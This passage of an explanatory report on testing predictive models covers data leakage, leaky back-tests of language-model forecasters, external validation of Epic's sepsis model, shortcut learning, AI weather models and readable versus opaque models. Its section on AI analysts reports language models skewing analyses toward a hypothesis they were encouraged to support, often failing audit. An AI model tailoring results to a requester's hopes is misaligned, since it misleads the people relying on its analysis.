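Katsikopoulos and colleagues disclosed a small flaw in the comparison between Google's model and the simple rule of using last week's figure as the forecast. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and the rule had used the revised figures, which a forecaster could not have had at the time. For the weeks where first-release figures exist, using them gave the rule an average error of 0.27 points, against 0.42 for Google's model, so the rule was still more accurate, though by a slightly smaller margin.

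Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. It makes a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight kinds, all of which could occur at the benefits agency.

| Kind of leakage | How the agency could cause it |
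|---|---|
| No held-out data | It tests the model on the claims it trained on |
| Preparing all the data together | It fills in missing incomes using averages that include the test claims |
| Choosing variables on all the data | It picks the 20 facts that best match fraud in the whole file, and only then sets test claims aside |
| Duplicates | The same claim is in both the training and the test data |
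| Illegitimate variable | It includes "payment suspended", which caseworkers enter after they find fraud |
| Training on the future | It trains on claims from 2025 and tests on claims from 2023 |
| Related records | It puts one claim from a household in the training data and another in the test data |
| Biased test set | It leaves out the claims that investigators found hard to decide |

The third kind is easy to miss because the agency did hold out some claims for testing. But it chose the 20 facts partly because they matched fraud in those claims, so a fact that matched by luck will still appear to predict fraud when tested on them. An illegitimate variable can be just as hard to notice in a file with hundreds of columns. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from variables that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

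Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which continues their list, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Nearly a quarter of those papers came from one review of legal research, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers. The reviewers were looking for errors, so these counts don't measure how common leakage is across science. Most of them also read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors. Leakage can go unnoticed even in a prestigious journal. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that other researchers had cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

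Leakage can reverse a conclusion, as it did in research on predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, an older and much simpler method, and the same four contained leakage. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values, and one used variables that stood in for the outcome.

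After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than the simple ones in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale that measures the chance that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace. The leaks had favoured complex models because those have more capacity to pick up spurious patterns. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no margin of error or significance test for their comparisons. One had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so its score of 0.85 could plausibly have been anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

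Nobody could have found these leaks by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions in which researchers must argue that each kind of leakage is absent. They found that the sheet would have caught every leak in the four faulty papers. Researchers can still fill it in wrongly, and a reader can check the answers only with access to the code and data, so a buyer of a model would need to ask the vendor for both.

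### Forecasters that may have read the answers

Analysts often test a forecasting method with a back-test, in which the method predicts past events as if from an earlier date. This is difficult with language models because they train on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include news of the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak. Sometimes a model can deduce the answer from the fact that the question is in the test. For example, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was a fair question in 2021. But a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because the test uses questions with known answers and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and 10% in another had a flaw of this sort.

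A model's training data may include information from after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023 after Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November. They concede that the description may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. They also warn that a claim that a model matches human forecasters may be circular if the model found and copied their published forecasts.

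Many forecasting systems also search the web, with a date filter to keep out later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 questions. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major later information. For 41% and 55%, a page revealed the answer outright. One page about missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners kept updating it until 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar with news from December 2023.

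El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model answer 93 questions and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer. They had picked questions for which Google returned at least one page with the answer, so the experiment shows how much a leak can help but doesn't measure how much leaks inflate a typical back-test.

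Even a partial leak can make a model look much more accurate than it is. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the leak-free forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls by a share of 1 − (1 − w)², or w(2 − w). Suppose the leak-free forecast for an event that did happen was 40%, which scores 0.36. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score by 75%, to 0.09.

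The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared five models' scores on earlier and later questions in the same way, but used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have seen an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions and so failed the check. The likely reason is that a model's training data is more informative about the world just after the cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions are used.

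Analysts need an outside reference to measure the leak. If the model's cutoff date is reliable, they can look for a sudden jump in errors there, because without leakage errors should rise gradually. They can also compare the model with a second one that cannot have seen the answers, provided its knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Zhang and Stadie used these methods and found a sign of leakage at one model's cutoff. Five other models that had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, although the tests could have missed a small leak.

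Builders can also try to prevent leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four barriers: a date filter on searches, a language model that screens the results for later information, date limits on other data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims and checks when each became known, because telling the model to ignore later events does not work reliably. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a stored copy of the web from the right date, but they did not test this. The cleanest test is still to record forecasts of future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years.

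### Choosing among many analyses

An analyst who tries many methods on one data set and reports the best result has the same problem as one who tries many variables. If there is nothing to find and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent analyses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Even someone who runs a single analysis may be choosing among many if different data would have led her to clean or group them differently, a problem statisticians call the garden of forking paths.

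In a well-known experiment, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger version with AI analysts. Four language models from 2025 analysed the football data and two other data sets, on programming and political opinions. Each analyst received a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and made all the other decisions itself. Of the 4,946 runs, 67% passed an audit by another AI system.

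The analysts often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, even in runs that passed the audit. Their conclusions also depended on their instructions. Bertran and colleagues told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Among the most strongly encouraged analysts, 57% of runs failed the audit, and excluding failed runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. A manager who mentions what she expects to find is therefore less of a danger than one who keeps asking for new attempts until she gets the result she wants.

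AI assistants have made it very easy to try another analysis. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to disclose the exact prompts and show the results of the reasonable alternatives. This is feasible because an organisation can use the same tools to run a hundred analyses and see how widely the results differ. But the auditor in their study was also a language model, and it may share blind spots with the analysts it checks.

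Held-out data become less reliable in the same way when a team uses them repeatedly. Suppose the benefits agency tests 20 models on the 50 frauds from its random sample, and each model really catches 80% of fraud. If the models' misses are unrelated, the best model will typically catch 45 of the 50, and the agency will believe it has found one that catches 90% of fraud.

### The test, in order

The following procedure guards against all of these faults, provided the team does not skip ahead.

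1. Before anyone sees a result, write down when the model will make each prediction, how you will measure success, and which baselines it must beat. Include the rule the organisation uses now, a short formula with a few variables chosen by an expert and, for anything that changes over time, the latest known value. State how large a lead would justify the opaque model.
2. Split the data before cleaning them. Remove duplicates, keep all the records of one person or household on the same side, and hold back the most recent period if the model will predict the future. Set aside a validation set for comparing versions and a final test set. Give the final set to someone outside the team, who keeps it locked.
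3. Fill in missing values, choose variables and train the model using the training data alone.
4. List the date on which each variable becomes known, and have someone who understands the work justify its use. Use figures as they stood on the day of the prediction, without later revisions. If one variable does most of the work, investigate it first.
5. Shuffle the target at random among the training and validation records, and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of variables. There is now nothing real to find, so a model that consistently beats chance on the validation set points to a leak in the procedure. Repeating this a hundred times also shows how good a score luck can produce. With data over time, move whole seasons or years together so that the slow rises and falls remain. This test won't catch an illegitimate variable, because shuffling breaks that variable's link with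 the target as well.
6. Keep a log of every version and every analysis, with the prompts given to any AI assistant, and report how widely the results vary.
7. Choose one model, freeze it, and open the final test set once. Score the model and the baselines on the same cases, and report the difference with a margin of error. If the model fails and the team revises it, the revised model needs a new final test set.

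The agency could run its final test on newly arrived claims. It would score them, seal the scores, and then investigate a random 10,000, as it did for its earlier sample. Suppose the opaque model catches 33 of the 50 frauds and the agency's existing rule catches 30, with each flagging the same number of claims. Both catch the same 25, the model alone catches another eight, and the rule alone another five. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to five about 58% of the time. The agency should keep its rule unless a larger test shows a clearer lead.

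## Testing in places, periods and extremes the model has not seen

A locked test set measures how a model performs on cases like those in the set. Suppose a vendor builds its fraud model on claims from three other agencies and holds out a random tenth of them for the final test. If one office found most of the fraud and happened to type its claims in capital letters, capitals will predict fraud equally well in the training and test data. The benefits agency has no such office, so the model will do worse there, and the vendor's score does not measure how much worse.

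The remedy is external validation, a test on data from a place, organisation or period that played no part in building the model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which a statistician could have understood, but it was opaque because Epic kept the details secret.

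In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

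The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, according to NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung research institute. Yet it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so roughly seven alerts in eight were false. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, the patients an alert could help most.

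The change of hospital does not explain the whole gap. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria from the CDC and Medicare, the public insurer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which is close to leakage, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. An external validation tests the target, the variables and the new setting together, so it can reveal a fault but may not show which of them caused it.

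A model's performance can also depend on which patients a hospital treats. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each health system can retune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version performed better at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. By August 2025, 95 organisations used the new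 version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

The four systems differed greatly from one another. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alerts. The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only 42% of the total there (60% of the remaining 70%).

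Every system had retuned the model on its own patients, so this was closer to a test in a new period than in a new place. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three hospitals in the Boston area. Clinicians did not see its scores, so alerts could not influence the antibiotic and culture orders that help define sepsis.

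| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, untuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

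These figures count each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. By this measure the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay makes the model look more accurate because it ignores false alerts more than eight hours before onset in patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis also have little time to trigger a false alert, because half of them leave within five hours.

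The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Retuning may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also counted differently. They disagree more sharply about repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them to reduce the alert burden, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. This was probably because the silence after early false alerts blocked later true ones. A validation should therefore include any rule that changes which alerts people see.

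Other medical systems have had problems similar to those of Epic's model. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, describe how IBM tested its Watson cancer adviser on selected cases from one institution. They also cite software that improved bowel polyp detection in earlier tests but, in a randomised trial in community practice, did not increase detection of clinically important growths and made the procedure longer.

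### A model that recognised the hospital

Some models fail in new places because they have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the target in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about a third of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% were. The AUC was 0.93 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana.

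X-rays from different hospitals differ in small ways, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Another network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia, because the disease is about thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other hospital, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.86 on the combined test set.

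To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which the two hospitals' rates were either equal or differed tenfold. The tenfold difference raised the score on held-out images but not in Indiana. Pooling data from several hospitals created the shortcut here, although it is usually good practice.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model that learns a shortcut uses the wrong cue because doing so improves its fit to the data. In other cases, several models that use different cues fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

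A simple epidemic model can fit early case counts equally well with parameter values that predict very different outcomes. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If cases are growing by about 10% a day, β = 0.2 and D = 10 fit the data, and so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. In the first case, each patient infects two others in total, and the epidemic eventually reaches about 80% of the population. In the second, each patient infects 1.2 others, and it reaches about 31%. Held-out data from the same early weeks can't distinguish the two.

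Neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that training can produce models that score alike on ordinary tests but perform differently under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Tests that deliberately change the conditions in this way are called stress tests.

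A stress test result applies only to the exact copy of the model tested. If the vendor retrains the model with the same code and data, the new copy may have the same test score and still fail under stress. A team can train several copies and keep the one that does best under stress, but it then needs new stress tests to check that copy, just as it would need a new test set after choosing by test score.

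### Why the past seldom contains a close match

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) argue in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that even a very large data set seldom contains something close to every new case. They consider the simplest way to forecast from data alone, which is to find the past day most like today and predict that tomorrow will resemble the day that followed it.

A theorem of Henri Poincaré's guarantees that a deterministic system with a limited range of states will eventually come back close to an earlier one. The mathematician Mark Kac worked out the average wait, which is inversely proportional to the probability of being in the region that counts as close. Suppose it takes D independent numbers to describe the system, and a match must lie within a region covering a fraction ε of each number's range. That region contains about ε^D of all the states, so the number of records needed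 grows as

(1/ε)^D

At 10% precision (ε = 0.1), six dimensions need about a million records and twenty need about 10^20. The benefits agency, with 10 million claims a year, would take ten trillion years to collect that many. In twenty dimensions, 5% precision multiplies the requirement by another million. The formula shows how fast the requirement grows but gives only a rough estimate of the number of records needed.

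The effective dimension, D, can be much smaller than the number of recorded variables if many of them move together. Tides have a low effective dimension, so past records are enough to predict them. Weather has a higher one, and forecasters succeeded in predicting it by using theory. They calculate tomorrow's weather from equations of fluid motion, simplified to leave out fast waves that don't affect it. They can do this even when the starting conditions have never occurred before.

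AI weather models now rival these physics-based forecasts after training on only a few decades of records. They learn a rule for the next few hours instead of searching for a matching day, and they can apply it to combinations of conditions that are not in the records. Their usual training records also come from a physics model adjusted to fit observations, so the data already contain some theory. Hosni and Vulpiani's argument is therefore strong against matching whole cases but weaker against learning in general. A learned rule may still fail in conditions very different from those in its training records.

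### A weather model without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the neural network FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. FourCastNet predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

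Cyclones with lower pressure at their centre are stronger. Sun and colleagues deleted every training record in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5. Because this cut the data by a quarter, they also trained a control version after deleting the same number of records at random from those without strong storms. They trained each version five times, to allow for chance variation, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

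The full and control versions forecast the storms' growth fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, growth slowed sharply near the 988 hPa cut-off. Its pressures barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms went below 970. When this version started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. In practice, this would mean forecasting a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming, with nothing in the output to signal the error.

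The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. These versions did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than the version trained without any strong tropical cyclones, evidently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The training data for that version still included many equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help because such storms work differently. An event can therefore be new to a model even when every measurement lies within the range of its training data.

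The experiment covered one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but retraining them is expensive. After work on several newer models, Hassanzadeh said in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that a model trained without such an event is unlikely to predict it reliably. The team now proposes combining AI with physics-based simulations.

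Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which compares newer AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. For 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the location better in about 90% of cases. But FGN and GenCast, also from DeepMind, made peak winds too weak in the early and middle parts of the forecast, where the physics-based forecasts were closer. The researchers argue that weak winds alone don't prove a general failure, since both models largely reproduced the relation between wind and pressure. They did not withhold any storms from training, so their results neither repeat nor refute the experiment. An emergency planner could reasonably use such a model for a storm's path and still want a physics-based forecast of its strength.

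### How to test beyond the original data

The agency should start with an out-of-time test. If it expects to use a model for a year or two after training, the vendor can train on claims up to the end of 2023 and test on claims from 2025. The difference between that score and the score on held-out claims from the training years gives a first estimate of how quickly the model goes out of date.

To test the model in places it has not seen, the vendor can leave out one office at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing one. It should report the worst office's result as well as the average. Ranking claims by office alone, as Zech and colleagues ranked X-rays by hospital, shows how much of the model's score could come from a shortcut. These offices may share software and habits, so the agency also needs to run the finished model on its own claims without acting on the output, check it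 against a random sample as before, and use the results to set the threshold. With only 50 frauds in the sample, a measured catch rate of 80% could be off by about 11 points either way.

The next step is a stress test by subgroup. The sepsis results from Tuttle and colleagues show what an overall figure can hide.

| Age | Sepsis cases caught | Patients without sepsis flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
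| Under 34 | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |
| All | 62% | 12% | 0.86 |

The youngest group had only 54 cases, so its true catch rate could be from about 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the overall 62%. Results varied much less by sex and race, so an operator that checked only those two would have missed the largest difference.

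Stress tests should also change the conditions, for example by using claims on a new form or leaving a commonly missing field blank. The agency could also copy the cyclone experiment by having the vendor retrain the model on data with all organised fraud removed, then checking whether it flags any organised fraud. This would cost far less than retraining a weather model.

Simulation can supply extreme cases where no real ones exist, though they are only as believable as the model that produces them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model produced a storm resembling Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower.

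The last step is to list the only conditions under which the model may be used. The list should name the offices, periods, types of claim and groups of people that the tests covered, along with any data that must be present. Minimum and maximum values are not enough, because an unfamiliar kind of case can have every value within those limits.

The document should also state what share of cases will fall outside the range and who will handle them. Epic's rule about the first hour is such a limit, and it left almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan without a usable score. The agency's software should withhold the score for any claim outside the range and send the claim to a caseworker. If the model fails its test for a group or office, the agency can exclude that group or office from the range, or have the vendor retune the model and repeat the tests on new claims.

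## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

A test finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. An operator can give people a chance of noticing other faults by using a readable model, or by keeping an opaque one and adding a tool that explains its outputs.

### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protection

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the researchers still refused to use the neural networks on patients.

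In the same project, a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive. The child-welfare records had the same defect, and testing on held-out data could not reveal it in either case.

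The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have corrected this error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks might contain. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where the weight on asthma was visible and easy to change.

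Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible readable model called a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM has a curve for each variable that converts the patient's value into points, and it adds up the points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Their version also included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The comparison did not include a neural network.

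The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The data listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because normal rates had been recorded as zeros. An expert can redraw a misleading curve or set it to zero. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether a curve is misleading depends on how the model is used. The unrepaired model suits an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

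Reading the model revealed the problem because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. It would not have helped with a variable nobody had expectations about. Setting the curve to zero is also a guess, since the records can't show how asthma patients would have fared at home. A readable model can also hide an effect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) warns that a GAM may show no effect for race because training has moved the effect to a related variable such as zip code, so an expert who checks only the race curve will find nothing wrong.

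### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that operators should use readable models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone. She says an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second model that approximates the first. If the second model matched the first perfectly, the operator wouldn't need the first. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which.

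She adds that complicated models are easy to misuse. COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether to allow for it.

These objections would carry less weight if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin's central premise is that they usually aren't when the data are tables of meaningful variables. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model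 of loan default and then explain it. Readable models were just as accurate as the opaque ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision tree that matched the opaque models on the same data while sorting applicants into only seven groups.

Rudin argues that simple models do so well because most tables of data allow a great many equally accurate models, and some of them are likely to be simple. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) had called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a formula, and many of the resulting formulas typically have an error within 1% of the best.

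*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces the effect to chance in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that no record contains, such as whether he finds a job. Complex models overfit to these chance events, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are about as good as the best among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simple, accurate models exist under certain assumptions. The proof requires that each complex model have a simple one close to it, which an operator can seldom confirm in advance. The operator therefore has a good reason to look for a simple model but can't be sure of finding one.

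### Breiman's argument for opaque models

Breiman himself concluded the opposite. He thought accuracy generally requires complex methods, and he advised analysts to pursue accuracy first and then try to understand the model. His main evidence came from random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 decision trees, each grown with some randomness. He gave single trees an A+ for readability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for readability and an A+ for prediction.

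| Task | Error, single tree | Error, forest | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that whether accuracy conflicts with readability depends on the problem. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model can keep improving as it captures more detail. But two people with identical records can have different outcomes, which no model can tell apart from those records alone. Breiman's table largely fits her distinction, since the forest helped most with letters and digits and hardly at all with diabetes. Rudin also objects that his trees came from a 1984 method that never searches for the best tree overall.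 Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, so the table exaggerates how much accuracy is lost today by choosing a readable model.

Benefit fraud probably belongs with the uncertain problems. A claim is either fraudulent or not, but the facts on file don't settle which.

### Where opaque models win: weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, opaque models now match or beat physics-based ones in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a neural network in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the network's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables. The physics-based model was a strong baseline, since a recent upgrade had improved its scores outside the tropics by several percent, according to Haiden and Chevallier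 in *Forecast performance 2025*. In the United States, the weather agency NOAA runs sets of AI forecasts that are about as good as its physics-based sets and need 9% of the computing. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* adds that the two sets combined beat either one alone on most measures.

The lead can be larger for hurricanes. In a preliminary comparison over 13 Atlantic storms, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main American physics model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). The comparison left out ECMWF's model, which is usually better than the American one. A University at Albany team has since tested Google's model on 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方*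 (商傳媒, 2026) reports that it beat NOAA's hurricane models at every range from one to five days, but tended to underestimate peak strength and give too narrow a range of probabilities.

Physics-based models still forecast record-breaking heat and wind better than AI models do, according to a *Science Advances* study described in GeekWeek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań*. This agrees with the experiment in which a network trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them.

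A physics model isn't readable in the way a scoring rule is, but its equations have a known meaning. Forecasters can use a model without such equations because they learn within days whether each forecast was right. They also keep the physics model running, and ECMWF (2026) upgraded both systems on the same day in May. The benefits agency has neither safeguard. It learns the truth only about the claims it investigates, often months later.

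### Recent comparisons, and what they selected

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models perform better where conditions change and data are scarce, and complex ones where the rules are stable and data are plentiful. He scored 15 fields on an index of these features, and the index pointed to the better kind of model in 13. Simple models performed better in eight of the fields and complex ones in seven, so the result gives little support for preferring simple models in general. Lukas calls the exercise exploratory. He included only fields with published comparisons under changing conditions, and he acknowledges that this leaves out fields such as language modelling, where complex models are clearly better.

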